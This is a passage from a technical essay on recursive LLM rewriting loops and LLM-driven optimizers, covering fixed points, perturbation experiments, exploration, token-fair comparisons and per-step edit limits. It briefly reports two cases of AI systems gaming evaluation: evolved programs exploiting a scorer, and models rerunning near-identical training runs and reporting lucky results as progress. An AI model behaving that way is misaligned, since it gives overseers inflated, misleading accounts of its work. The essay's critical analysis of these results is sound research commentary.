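The classification also depends on how close texts must be to count as similar. Tacheny's method divided the 50 rounds of the rewriting loop into five successive groups with a strict setting, two with a middle setting and one with a loose setting. At the middle setting, the loop left its first group at about the time the emotional vocabulary appeared.

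The experiment ran each instruction only once, so it illustrates the definitions but gives weak support to Tacheny's claim that the prompt controls the type of behaviour. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, ran similar instructions on GPT-4o-mini, with 1,350 runs each, and labelled them differently. Paraphrasing oscillated, while summarizing and negating collapsed into a standard form, a summary followed by its opposite, that kept the subject of the starting text. The two results do not contradict each other, because the models, prompts and measurements all differ. They suggest that "contractive" or "exploratory" describes a whole set-up, including the measurement, rather than a fixed property of an instruction.

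The problem gets worse when a text contains important numbers. Suppose a rewrite of the delivery plan changes the departure from 8:15 to 9:15, making every arrival an hour later. Both plans have the same van, stops and customers, so their embeddings would probably be almost identical. In a plan of 1,000 characters, the edit distance is 0.1%, a twentieth of the limit that Wu and colleagues use for approximate convergence. An exact comparison of the texts would catch the change, and a direct comparison of departure times and stop orders would also show what it was.

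### How much text moves a loop

Kaplanski's main experiments tested how well a settled loop resists disturbance. GPT-4o-mini ran for 30 rounds, and Kaplanski inserted text in round 15. An *appending* loop adds each output to the end of a growing transcript, a *replacing* loop keeps only the latest output, and a *dialogue* loop adds labelled turns by two speakers. The prompt held at most the last 12,000 characters. To see where a loop had ended up, Kaplanski sorted embeddings of the recent text into 12 clusters and compared each disturbed run with an undisturbed run from the same start.

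When about 40 tokens from another run of the same kind were inserted into appending loops, half the disturbed runs ended in a different cluster from their undisturbed twins. The estimate of 40 tokens is rough, with a 95% interval from 9 to 242. The 50% share also overstates the effect of the insertion, because two undisturbed runs from the same start ended in different clusters 35% of the time. With 400 inserted tokens, the share was 67%, 32 points above that baseline. Off-topic text had no clear effect at any length tested.

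Lasting moves were rarer. After an insertion of 400 tokens, 36% of runs jumped to another cluster at once and were still outside their original cluster at the end. Only 16% were still in the cluster they had jumped to. The limit on prompt length explains much of this, since the inserted text dropped out of the prompt within 10 to 15 rounds. When Kaplanski let the loop keep its whole history, the share of runs that jumped and ended outside their original cluster rose to 53%, and with 1,500 tokens it reached 79%. A short memory thus helps a loop recover from a stray remark but also makes it lose a useful correction.

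In replacing loops, 90% to 98% of runs ended in a different cluster after an inserted text of 80 or 200 tokens overwrote the model's output. That output was all the loop carried forward, so the loop in effect started again from a new text. When Kaplanski instead showed the model the same text for one round and kept the model's own output as the next version, the share fell to between 12% and 32%. For a delivery plan that the loop rewrites in place, a faulty step that overwrites the plan is therefore a greater danger than a misleading comment that the model reads once.

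Off-topic text easily diverted dialogue loops. After a five-token insertion, 62% of them were in a different cluster from matching runs without the insertion, and longer insertions did not steadily increase that share. The loops became somewhat harder to divert over time. An 80-token insertion diverted 78% of runs in round 15 and 52% in round 25. These figures include the divergence that would have occurred without any insertion.

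### Why a fixed point is not evidence of correctness

Suppose the delivery plan says that the van leaves at 8:00, takes 15 minutes for each of the first six stops, including the drive to the next one, and reaches the seventh at 9:15. The six stops take 90 minutes, so the van will arrive at 9:30, ten minutes after the seventh customer's window closes.

If a plan contains a faulty sum, a loop with the instruction "make this plan clearer and keep all the figures" might tidy the wording in the first round and return the plan unchanged from then on. The plan is then an exact fixed point, but it is still wrong because the instruction forbids correcting the sum. An instruction to fix any mistakes would help only if the model detected the error. If it missed the error every time, the plan would again come back unchanged. $P(x) = x$ shows only that this model, with this instruction, makes no further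 changes.

A correct text may also fail to be a fixed point. Tacheny's sentence about music had no errors, but the loop kept rewriting it from the first round on. Continued changes therefore don't show that a text still has errors.

Repeated revision can still improve a text. Wu and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compare versions of ten abstracts, and it preferred the tenth version to both the original and the first revision every time. The average clarity score rose from 4.0 to 5.0 out of 5, and the score for faithfulness to the original abstract's technical content was perfect throughout. However, a revision that repeated a false result from the original would also get full marks for faithfulness. Wu and colleagues suggest stopping once the edits stay small, which is a sensible way to save model calls but doesn't test whether the claims are true.

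Asking a second model whether it would change anything adds only limited assurance. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, rotating among models from three developers did not break the cycles, and the other models' paraphrases became more predictable to Llama 3 8B as the rounds went on. Models that tend to produce the same wordings may also overlook the same mistakes, although the experiments did not test this. The delivery plan needs a check that does not depend on what a model would write next, such as the simulator, which adds up the minutes and reports that the van reaches the seventh stop ten minutes after the window has closed.

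## Local and distant proposals in loops with a score

When a loop has a score, the proposer can work on a version that already scores well, which is called *exploitation*, or try a version unlike any so far, which is called *exploration*. The *novelty* of a proposal is its distance from the most similar earlier version. *Coverage* is the share of the search space that the loop's proposals have reached.

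The right measure of distance depends on the artifact. For round trips through 60 cities, *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the survey's) uses the share of one route's links between cities that are missing from the other. Reversing one stretch of a route replaces two of its 60 links, a distance of 3%. Swapping two cities in different parts of the route replaces four links, a distance of 7%. Two unrelated random routes are about 97% apart.

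### Stagnation and scatter

A loop *stagnates* when its proposals stay close to an early solution and none of them improves it. Suppose the van in the delivery plan leaves at 8:00 and makes 14 stops on time. If it leaves a little later, it makes 13. It also makes 13 if it leaves 5 to 45 minutes earlier, because it meets the school traffic. Leaving at 7:00 would get 18. If the proposer moves the departure by only five or ten minutes at a time, every change results in fewer on-time stops, so the departure stays at 8:00.

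In *scatter*, proposals are far apart and don't build on earlier plans. Suppose a plan gets 15 of 20 stops on time, and swapping one particular pair of stops would add a sixteenth. There are 190 pairs, so a proposer that tries the swaps one by one needs at most 190 rounds. A proposer that writes a new order each round has to get all 16 stops right without starting from the earlier plan. Elitist retention keeps the plan with 15 and shows it to the proposer, but doesn't ensure that the proposer builds on it.

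The best score stays flat in both stagnation and scatter, so a chart of scores does not distinguish them. The distance between each proposal and the version it came from is small in stagnation and large in scatter. The two problems need opposite remedies. For example, a cap on the change per round would help against scatter but make stagnation worse.

### Fifteen models on the same tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared 15 language models on eight tasks: two routing problems, two prompts to improve, two equations to recover from data, and two packing problems that called for a rule written as code. For each task, all models started from the same set of solutions. The team showed the model up to three solutions from the best 20%, with their scores, and asked for a better one. Each model ran twice on each task, and most runs had 30 rounds of ten proposals, for about 72,000 proposals in total.

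A model's best result on a task in 12 separate attempts without search explained about 10% of the variation in final scores. Average novelty explained 0.1%. The share of rounds that produced a new best score explained 20%, but this correlation partly follows from how the final score is calculated. A run's final score is its starting score plus all its improvements, so runs that improve often tend to finish higher.

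The distance between a proposal and the versions in its prompt is more informative. Among models with equal ability to solve the task directly, those whose edits were one standard deviation larger had final scores 0.33 standard deviations lower. The team then added the *local refinement rate*, the share of valid proposals that beat the versions they came from. With this measure included, the link between edit size and final score almost vanished (0.02), while the refinement rate was strongly linked to final score (0.53). Large edits therefore seem to go with poor results because they improve on their starting point less often.

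Novelty turned out to help under some conditions. For each round, Zhang and colleagues measured *spatial entropy*, which is high when the round's proposals spread widely and low when they cluster. Let $h$ be the number of standard deviations by which a round's spread exceeds the average. In their fitted model, one extra standard deviation of novelty went with a change in the rate of new best scores of

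$$0.070 - 0.090\,h$$

standard deviations. That is +0.16 in a tightly clustered round ($h=-1$), +0.07 in an average one and −0.02 in a widely spread one ($h=1$). Novelty thus went with more improvement only while the search stayed fairly local. The same pattern, at about half the strength, held between novelty in one round and improvement in the next. All these effects are small next to the effect of time, since new best scores became much rarer as runs went on.

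Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B did about equally well on the 60-city problem without search. During search, Gemini's routes gathered in one region and kept getting shorter, while Mistral's remained novel but improved little. On a scale of 0 to 100, Gemini finished with an average of 89 on the two routing problems and Mistral with 47. But Mistral finished ahead on the equations (92 to 86) and the packing rules (68 to 59), so a model whose proposals scatter on one kind of artifact may search well on another.

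These results are correlations between models that differ in many ways. Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment with two models of similar ability without search, in which the one with a low refinement rate took over part of the work from the one with a high rate. On the 60-city problem and a packing problem, final scores fell steadily as the share of work done by the model with the low rate grew. On a prompt task, the effect was smaller and less regular. The experiment shows that the choice of proposer affects the outcome, but not that smaller edits would improve a given model's results, because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, swapping the model changes more than its refinement rate. The models are also old, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the strongest.

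### Coverage compared with classical optimizers

In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models on problems where knowledge from training should help little. Each model had 50 tries to find the lowest value of an unknown function, and was given only the allowed range and the results of its own earlier tries. The main comparison was with CMA-ES, which draws points from a normal distribution and adjusts that distribution as scores come in.

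To measure coverage, the team drew a circle centred on the average position of all the points tried, reaching the farthest one, and divided its area by the area of the search space. With five variables, a five-dimensional ball replaces the circle. The measure is crude because one outlier can dominate it. If 49 points sit at the centre of a square with sides of length 1 and a 50th lies half a unit away, coverage is 75%.

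| Problems | Language model beat CMA-ES | Coverage, language model | Coverage, CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented functions | 82 of 100 | 35% | 45% |
| 100 physical systems | 40 of 100 | 22% | 71% |
| 48 standard test functions, two variables | 26 of 48 | 26% | 37% |
| 48 standard test functions, five variables | 13 of 48 | 20% | 41% |

The figures are averages over the three models. On all four sets, the language models explored less of the search space than CMA-ES and tended to move in one direction from the best point found. Redko and colleagues call this *greedy*, meaning that each step is chosen for immediate improvement.

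Greedy search was enough for the invented functions, which have many low points. Each function's score was the absolute value of a formula in two variables, so the best possible score was 0. Where such a formula changes sign, it equals zero along a whole curve, which a short descent from almost anywhere can reach. In the physical problems, the model had to recover two hidden numbers, such as the size and frequency of a pendulum's swing, from the error in the predicted motion. Redko and colleagues attribute the losses on these problems to isolated optima, which a local search can easily miss. That is plausible, but the comparison did not test the effect of isolation alone, because the two sets of problems also differ in other ways.

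On the five-variable functions, DeepSeek-V3.2 fell further behind CMA-ES when both had 100 tries instead of 50. It beat CMA-ES on 5 of 48 problems, down from 12. Its coverage rose from 17% to 26%, while that of CMA-ES rose from 41% to 66%.

In a separate probe, the team gave each model ten random points on a simple bowl-shaped function and asked for five more. The next proposal was always near the best of the ten, even when the prompt told the model to imitate Bayesian optimization, a method that deliberately tests regions where its predictions are uncertain. Staying near the best point is sensible on a bowl-shaped function, so the probe shows a strong tendency but not necessarily a mistake. The same tendency appeared when the models tuned the parameters of fixed programs for graphics chips. They tried a much narrower range of values than a classical tuner did, and their programs ran slower.

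The clearest experiment on exploration kept the same models and 50 tries but added a tree search, which made the models branch out from many earlier points. This raised average coverage on the invented functions from 35% to 96%, but the models without it still did better on 87 of those 100 problems and on 54 of the 100 physical ones. The tree search used its tries on new regions and rarely followed up a good one, although Redko and colleagues say their choice of settings was partly responsible.

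In a hybrid called Centaur, CMA-ES proposes each point, the language model may replace it, and CMA-ES is updated with the result either way. Centaur beat the plain language models on 67 of the 100 physical problems and 38 of the 48 five-variable ones. CMA-ES alone beat them on 60 and 35, so most of Centaur's advantage probably came from CMA-ES.

### Comparisons at equal cost

In independent sampling, a model writes every program from the task description alone, so its proposals are scattered. Comparing it with *evolutionary search*, which keeps a pool of good programs and asks the model to edit them, shows how much it helps to build on earlier versions. The usual comparison gives both methods the same number of proposals. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, point out that this favours evolutionary search, whose prompts include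 earlier programs and therefore use more tokens.

One study analyzed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks, all with GPT-5 mini. An evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens and an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000, so about six samples could be drawn with the tokens needed for one proposal. With equal token budgets, evolutionary search beat independent sampling by 5% or less, or did not beat it at all, on 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method.

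On the other three, it won by 23% to 28%. All three involved the Heilbronn problem, which is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Edits to a good arrangement kept producing better ones. Runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the two mathematical tasks showed the same split between Heilbronn and circle packing, and results from a third model showed that the size of the advantage also depends on the model.

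These margins may understate what evolution can do in long runs. The comparison ended when the 8,000 samples per task ran out, about a fifth of the way through the evolutionary runs. By then, doubling the number of samples improved the best score by less than 4% on every task, while the evolutionary runs were still improving.

The team also had to remove programs that exploited the scorer. On a task of scheduling 300 transactions, one evolutionary method's best program scheduled only three. The method appeared to beat sampling fivefold when such programs were included, but its advantage was 2% without them.

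Redko and colleagues found a larger benefit from building on earlier attempts when models wrote programs for graphics chips. Up to five successive revisions generally improved the programs more than five independent attempts followed by a sixth based on all of them. With so few attempts, independent sampling is unlikely to find a good program by luck.

### Optimizing a known measure and inventing a method

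Current models do better when a program can check the result than when the task calls for judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports fast progress in the abilities that AI research needs and growing difficulty in measuring them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful.

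Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, gave an agent 11,000 hours of computing on H100 graphics chips to find the best mixture of training data for a small model that reads images and text. The company's researchers had spent over 200,000 hours of experiments finding a mixture that scored 58.8%, and the agent raised the score to 62.8%. The agent could build on their findings, so the hours are not a fair measure of relative skill, but the result shows that a loop can improve on a baseline that experts have already worked hard to improve.

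Long runs can still stall. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent based on GPT-5 had up to 24 hours for each of 15 attempts at machine-learning research tasks. Its performance levelled off after about nine hours. It beat the baseline in only one attempt, which also beat the human researchers' solution. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, described a similar stall in a loop that tried to set training records, where Claude stopped every nine or ten hours and reported that it could not improve the record.

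Inventing a method is a harder test, because the best answer may lie far from anything in the starting code. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI asked models to find a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had not seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for slower training and for gains that did not come from the method. Its method appeared to copy earlier ones. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

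When progress stalled, both models reran nearly identical training runs and reported the lucky results, which looked like progress. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs of an unchanged method will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the method's average score.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw a similar limit when it had Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other recent models try to speed up training. The models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. Every technique in the winning runs resembled a published one.

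A shortage of distant ideas is only part of the explanation. Owen and Bye also tested two newer models that had probably seen the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the technique, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 began implementing the technique but abandoned it after several experiments with poor results. A new method can score worse than a well-tuned old one until someone has tuned it too, so a distant proposal may need many rounds of local work before its score reflects its potential.

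## Limits on how much may change per step

A step limit caps how much a new version may differ from the one before it. In the delivery loop, each round might be allowed to move at most two stops, or shift the departure by at most ten minutes. This counters scatter, because every proposal has to build on an existing plan, and it limits the damage one bad rewrite can do.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes such damage in an agent working on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. The agent used a growing document of instructions and lessons, which a language model rewrote in full at each step. Once the document was long, the model compressed it into a much shorter and less informative summary, and performance dropped sharply. The paper calls this *context collapse* and argues that any loop in which a model rewrites everything runs the same risk.

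Full rewrites can also lose material gradually. If each rewrite has a 98% chance of keeping any given lesson, only about 36% of the lessons survive 50 rewrites. A loop that may change only four passages per round leaves all the others unchanged.

### Trust regions

Step limits resemble the *trust regions* of numerical optimization. A trust region is the area around the current point in which an optimizer relies on its local evidence. The optimizer fits a simple model $m_t$ to the scores near the current point $x_t$, then takes the step $s$ that the model rates best among all steps no longer than a radius $\Delta_t$:

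$$\max_{s} \; m_t(x_t+s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|s\| \le \Delta_t.$$

It then measures the true score $f$ at the new point and compares the actual gain with the predicted one:

$$\rho_t = \frac{f(x_t+s)-f(x_t)}{m_t(x_t+s)-m_t(x_t)}.$$

If $\rho_t$ is close to 1, the model predicted well and the radius can grow. If it is small or negative, the radius shrinks.

Suppose a van that leaves at 9:00 makes 12 stops on time, and one that leaves at 8:55 makes 13. A straight line through these results predicts 18 stops for a departure at 8:30. If the van makes only 14 because several customers are not open yet, it gains 2 stops over the 9:00 departure instead of the predicted 6, so $\rho$ is 2/6, or 0.33. With a radius of ten minutes around 9:00, the optimizer would have tried 8:50, for which the line predicts 14 stops. If the van does make 14, $\rho$ is 1 and a longer step is worth trying.

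This idea applies directly to limiting changes in departure time, since they can be measured in minutes. For text, designers have to choose something to count, such as changed words, sentences or separate edits. $\rho$ is harder to carry over because a language model that suggests an edit normally gives no numerical prediction of the gain, so the loop can't check how large a change its evidence supports. Most text loops therefore set the limit in advance, usually on a schedule that tightens over time.

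### Early limits on words and sentences

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers*, compared several schedules for this limit while developing a prompt optimizer called GPO. They set the limit with an instruction in the meta-prompt on how many words the proposer may change. They tried no limit, a fixed limit, and limits that decayed to about 20% of the maximum, either linearly or along a cosine curve, which falls slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end. They also tried a *warm-up*, in which the limit rises from a low value over the first 5% of steps.

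The tests covered four reasoning and language tasks and three model pairings, with three runs per setting. The table gives the average accuracy when the proposer wrote a new prompt each round.

| Limit on changed words | GPT-3.5 writes for Llama 2 7B | GPT-4 writes for Llama 2 7B | GPT-4 writes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 43.2% | 66.4% |
| Fixed | 43.1% | 43.7% | 66.9% |
| Cosine decay | 43.8% | 45.0% | 67.8% |
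| Cosine decay with warm-up | 41.3% | 43.1% | 66.4% |

Cosine decay scored 1.1 to 1.8 points higher than no limit. These gains are small and come from old models, but they appeared in all three pairings. Adding a warm-up, which tightens the limit in the first 5% of steps, eliminated them. Tang and colleagues conclude that a prompt search needs wide exploration early and stability later. It is a little surprising that such a short warm-up could lower scores by as much as 2.5 points, so either the first few prompts largely determine the rest of the search or some of this difference is noise.

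Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DLPO*, instead limit the number of sentences that an update may modify, add or delete. They had noticed that TextGrad's prompts looked entirely different after a single update, and that runs with different random seeds ended with very different scores. If the proposer exceeds the limit, it must write a new version with only the most important changes. A second method, *textual dropout*, protects a random share of the sentences in each round, so a share of 30% protects three sentences of a ten-sentence prompt.

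The two devices together gave better and steadier results than plain TextGrad on grade-school maths and object counting, but the experiment did not separate their effects. Optimization reached good prompts sooner when the limit started high and then fell than when it stayed at one sentence per round.

The full DLPO method adds three techniques to the decaying limit: occasionally accepting worse prompts, comparing prompts with earlier good and bad ones, and simplifying the text. Trained on maths problems in several languages, it averaged 86.7% over three seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, while TextGrad averaged 61.8% with a standard deviation of 17.6. DLPO was much more consistent, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the limit from that of the other techniques.

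### How SkillOpt works

SkillOpt, Yang and colleagues' optimizer for skill documents, uses a step limit in a more elaborate loop. One model does tasks with the current skill, and a second model, the proposer, only edits the skill.

In each round, the first model attempts 40 training tasks. The proposer reads the failures and successes separately, in groups of eight, and suggests edits that each add, delete or replace a passage. It reads them in groups because a single failure tends to produce a fix that suits only that case. The proposer then merges overlapping suggestions, prioritizes those that correct failures, and ranks what remains. An edit ranks higher if it addresses a common failure, fills a gap in the skill, and gives general but concrete guidance. The loop applies only the top edits, up to a budget that by default starts at four and falls to two along a cosine curve.

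The new skill must then pass a *validation gate*. The first model uses it on a separate set of selection tasks, and the loop accepts the skill only if it scores strictly higher than the current one. This rule prevents changes with no measured benefit from accumulating, but it also rejects harmless edits that might have helped later.

For each rejected skill, the loop records which edits it tried, how far the score fell and which failures it had observed. The proposer receives this record for the rest of the *epoch*, which is one pass through the training tasks. The default run has four epochs.

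From the second epoch on, SkillOpt also makes a *slow update*. It runs the same 20 training tasks with the skills from the end of the previous and current epochs, then sorts the tasks into improvements, regressions, persistent failures and stable successes. The proposer uses this comparison to write guidance into a protected section of the skill, which ordinary edits can't change. This guidance must also pass the gate. The proposer also keeps private notes, called the *meta skill*, on which kinds of edit have helped or hurt.

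Yang and colleagues argue that the step limit makes records of failed edits useful. Such a record helps only while the skill still resembles the version on which the edit failed.

In the main runs with GPT-5.5, only one to four of the updates in each final skill's history passed the gate. The budget limits the number of edits but not their length, so a few edits can still make a skill much longer. A skill for answering questions about office documents grew about sixfold, from 145 to 883 tokens, with a single accepted update.

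### What SkillOpt's ablations support

An *ablation* removes one part of a system and repeats the test. Yang and colleagues ran ablations on three benchmarks: answering questions from search results, editing spreadsheets, and answering multiple-choice questions on advanced mathematics.

| Version of the loop | Search questions | Spreadsheets | Advanced maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 87.1% | 77.5% | 61.3% |
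| No edit budget | 84.6% | 75.7% | 57.3% |
| No record of rejected edits | 85.5% | 72.9% | 58.9% |
| No meta skill | 85.1% | 75.7% | 58.1% |
| No meta skill and no slow update | 86.3% | 55.0% | 59.7% |

The default beat the version with no budget on all three benchmarks, by 2.5, 1.8 and 4.0 points. The largest gap, on the maths benchmark, is weak evidence. That benchmark had 35 training questions, and the usual 2:1:7 split between training, selection and test questions implies about 120 test questions. Four points is then about five questions, and a score near 60% would have a standard error of about 4.4 points. The table gives one score per setting and doesn't show the spread over repeated runs.

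A second experiment varied the size of the budget.

| Edit budget | Search questions | Spreadsheets | Advanced maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5% | 77.5% | 62.1% |
| 2 | 86.7% | 77.5% | 60.5% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 78.2% | 56.5% |
| 8 | 87.0% | 73.6% | 66.9% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 78.2% | 65.3% |

There is no clear trend. The budget of four, nominally the default, scored 56.5% on maths here but 61.3% in the ablation. This 4.8-point gap is larger than the 4.0-point gap between the default and no budget. A difference in schedule is unlikely to explain it, because constant, linear and cosine schedules all scored between 61.3% and 62.9% on the same benchmark.

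A larger budget of 16 did better than the default on spreadsheets and maths, which suggests that small steps were not what helped. The benefit may come from ranking the suggestions and discarding the weakest, whatever the exact cut-off, but the experiments do not test that.

The paper's headline scores for GPT-5.5 on these benchmarks are 87.3%, 80.7% and 66.9%. These match the best results from the trials of budgets and schedules, not the default's results. On the spreadsheet benchmark, for example, a constant budget scored 80.7%, while the default scored 77.5%. Part of the headline gain may therefore come from choosing the best setting for each benchmark.

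In the most striking ablation result, removing both the meta skill and the slow update lowered the spreadsheet score by 22.5 points. Removing the meta skill alone lowered it by 1.8 points, so nearly all of the loss appears only when the slow update is also removed. On the other two benchmarks, removing both lowered scores by 0.8 and 1.6 points. The gate was still active, so the spreadsheet skill can't have got steadily worse on the selection tasks. The loop seems to have found fewer improvements, or ones that carried over less well to the test. A loss this large is unlikely to be noise from the choice of test questions, but a single unlucky run could still account for some of it.

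Yang and colleagues also credit the gate with keeping harmful edits out. That is plausible, since most candidates failed it, but their ablations do not include a run without the gate.

### DUET's schedule, worked through

Gao, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *DUET*, use a similar budget to improve two prompts in alternate rounds. One belongs to a *solver*, an agent that carries out tasks, and the other to a *grader*, an agent that scores and criticizes the solver's work. Each unbroken run of changed tokens counts as one edit. If an agent has already had $j$ updates out of a maximum of $J$, its next budget is

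$$\beta_j = \text{round}\left[\frac{\beta_{\max}+\beta_{\min}}{2} + \frac{\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min}}{2}\,\cos\frac{\pi j}{J}\right].$$

With a maximum of 4, a minimum of 2 and $J = 8$, the part in square brackets is $3 + \cos(\pi j/8)$. The budget is therefore 4 at the start, 3 in the middle and 2 at the end.

| Update | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
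| $j$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Before rounding | 4.00 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.38 | 3.00 | 2.62 | 2.29 | 2.08 |
| Budget | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Limit in force | none | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The last row differs from the one above it because each agent's first update is exempt from the limit. Both prompts usually start empty, so the first update has to write a complete one.

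The other limits are less strict than they appear. A revision passes immediately if it has at most 1.15 times the budgeted number of edits, which allows no extra edits at these budgets (1.15 × 4 is 4.6). If it has more, the proposer gets one chance to reduce the number, and the loop then rejects the revision only if it still has more than twice the budget. A revision with eight edits can therefore pass when the budget is four.

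Gao and colleagues tested three settings on a benchmark of financial research questions, running each setting three times. They measured the solver by its average score and the grader by how often it scored the better of two answers higher, with half credit for a tie.

| Edit budget | Solver | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| From 4 down to 2 | 96.5 ± 0.4 | 75.0 ± 2.9 |
| From 8 down to 4 | 95.7 ± 0.2 | 74.2 ± 2.9 |
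| No limit | 95.7 ± 0.3 | 67.2 ± 5.1 |

The solver did equally well with the loose budget and with no budget. The grader did much worse without a limit, scoring 67.2%, no better than the 67.9% it scored before any updates. With three runs and a spread of 5.1 points, this is suggestive but far from conclusive.

The limit mattered more here than in SkillOpt, possibly because DUET has no gate. Every revision that meets the budget takes effect, and the loop only stores the best versions separately. A damaging rewrite that SkillOpt would probably have rejected therefore becomes the starting point for later rounds.

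### The argument for step limits

The argument for limiting changes per step is that a loop collects its evidence by running the current version, so the evidence is about that version's failures. If the simulator reports that stop 7 is late because the van crosses the river twice, that is a good reason to move stop 7 but a much weaker reason to reorder all 20 stops, since most of the new plan's legs were not in the plan it ran.

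The next premise is that larger changes are more likely to break something. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of 15 models, those that made larger edits improved on their starting versions less often, which supports the premise indirectly. Larger bundles of edits also have more chances to include a harmful one. If 20% of edits are harmful and they occur independently, a bundle of four has a 41% chance of containing no harmful edit, and a bundle of 16 has a 3% chance. The larger bundle may still score better, since its good edits may outweigh the bad ones.

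Step limits also rest on the premise that the loop can learn more from testing a small change than a large one. The evaluator normally gives one score to all the edits in a step. If the score falls after two edits, the cause could be either edit or their combination. After 16 edits, there are 65,535 sets of edits that could be the cause. Gao and colleagues give a similar reason for updating the solver and the grader in alternate rounds, since a change in performance is then easier to trace to one of them.

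The last premise concerns what the evaluator does not test. Suppose a skill contains 100 rules and the test tasks depend on only 30 of them. A full rewrite could improve one of the 30, drop the other 70, and still pass a strict acceptance rule. A round limited to four edits, each affecting only one rule, can drop at most four. This is perhaps the strongest reason to use a step limit as well as an acceptance rule, which can't reject a loss that doesn't affect the score. However, the protection depends on how edits are counted. Under DUET's definition, replacing a whole section can be a single edit.

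These premises make it reasonable to expect that limiting the change per step will reduce losses and provide more information per evaluation. They do not imply that any particular limit is best, or that a loop with small steps will end with a higher score.

### Small edits with large effects

Limiting the size of an edit limits its effect only if small edits have small effects, and in prompts they often do not. For example, one of the edits by Pryzant and colleagues reversed the meanings of "Yes" and "No" in a prompt for spotting false statements, a change that takes only a few words.

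Wan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magic Words*, study this problem under the name *textual sharpness*. A prompt is sharp if it works well but some close paraphrase of it works badly. If $L(p)$ is the error of prompt $p$ on a set of questions, they define the error of its worst near neighbour as

$$L_S(p,\rho) = \max_{p'\,:\,d(p,p')\le \rho} L(p').$$

Here $d$ is the difference in meaning, as judged by a language model, and $\rho$ (unrelated to the ratio of gains above) is the largest difference that still counts as close. If a prompt has an error of 10% and its worst close paraphrase has an error of 30%, the prompt's sharpness is 20 points. In practice, the worst paraphrase is the worst of a small sample.

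Their method, TARE, searches for prompts with a low $L_S$. In each round, it writes several paraphrases of the current prompt and finds the one that does worst. The proposer sees both prompts and suggests improved candidates. The loop then paraphrases each candidate and keeps the one whose worst paraphrase does best.

Wan and colleagues also observed that rules about the output, such as "provide only the final numerical answer", are the most sensitive parts of a prompt, followed by advice on method, such as "think step by step". Style matters least, so it makes little difference whether the prompt describes the model as helpful or cheerful. Their scoring helps explain this order. It accepts only an exact match, so a model that counts the objects correctly but puts the number in a sentence may get no credit.

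A variant called ATARE uses this order to decide where to edit, and is less likely to change a part the more sensitive that part is. For example, if the sensitivities of the output rules, method and style were 4, 2 and 1, and the chance of an edit were inversely proportional to sensitivity, about 14% of edits would go to the output rules, 29% to the method and 57% to the style.

Across four tasks and five models, ATARE's prompts scored up to 14 points higher than TextGrad's and never lower, with ties only where the score was already stable. This supports the method, but the final prompt's accuracy does not measure how sharp ordinary prompts are. The models tested were also old, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, and newer models may be less sensitive to wording.

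The same objection applies to limiting characters or edits in a delivery plan, since the earlier slip from 8:15 to 9:15 changed only one character. A useful limit would count minutes for departure times and moved stops for the route. Where people already rely on the plan, it would count the promises a revision breaks. Even with such a limit, the loop has to evaluate every new version, however small the edit.

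### Small steps that add up

A step limit restricts local drift and leaves global drift almost free. If round $t$ may change at most $\beta_t$ things, the total number of changes after $T$ rounds can be as high as

$$\beta_1 + \beta_2 + \dots + \beta_T.$$

In the DUET example, the seven limited updates have nominal budgets of 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 edits, a total of 21, which is enough to replace most of a short prompt. Because the budget never falls below two, the possible total keeps growing for as long as the loop runs. Halving the limit each time, from 4 to 2 to 1 and so on, would keep the total below 8 however many rounds followed, but the search would soon stop.

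In one experiment, Gao and colleagues started the solver from a sensible published prompt instead of an empty one. About 60% of its tokens remained in the final prompt, and the solver's score rose from 93.3 to 95.0. Replacing the other 40% was evidently not a problem here, but it could be if a lawyer had approved the original wording.

Controlling global drift requires a second limit, measured from a fixed reference such as the original version or the last one a person approved. The delivery loop might let the departure shift by up to 10 minutes per round, but never more than 30 minutes from the published time. Without the second limit, six rounds could move the departure by an hour.

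SkillOpt's slow update covers a longer span than a single round, but it compares only neighbouring epochs. It also uses only 20 tasks, so one changed result shifts the success rate by five points. A decline of one or two points per epoch would be hard to detect, even if it continued for the whole run.

### Limits that trap the search

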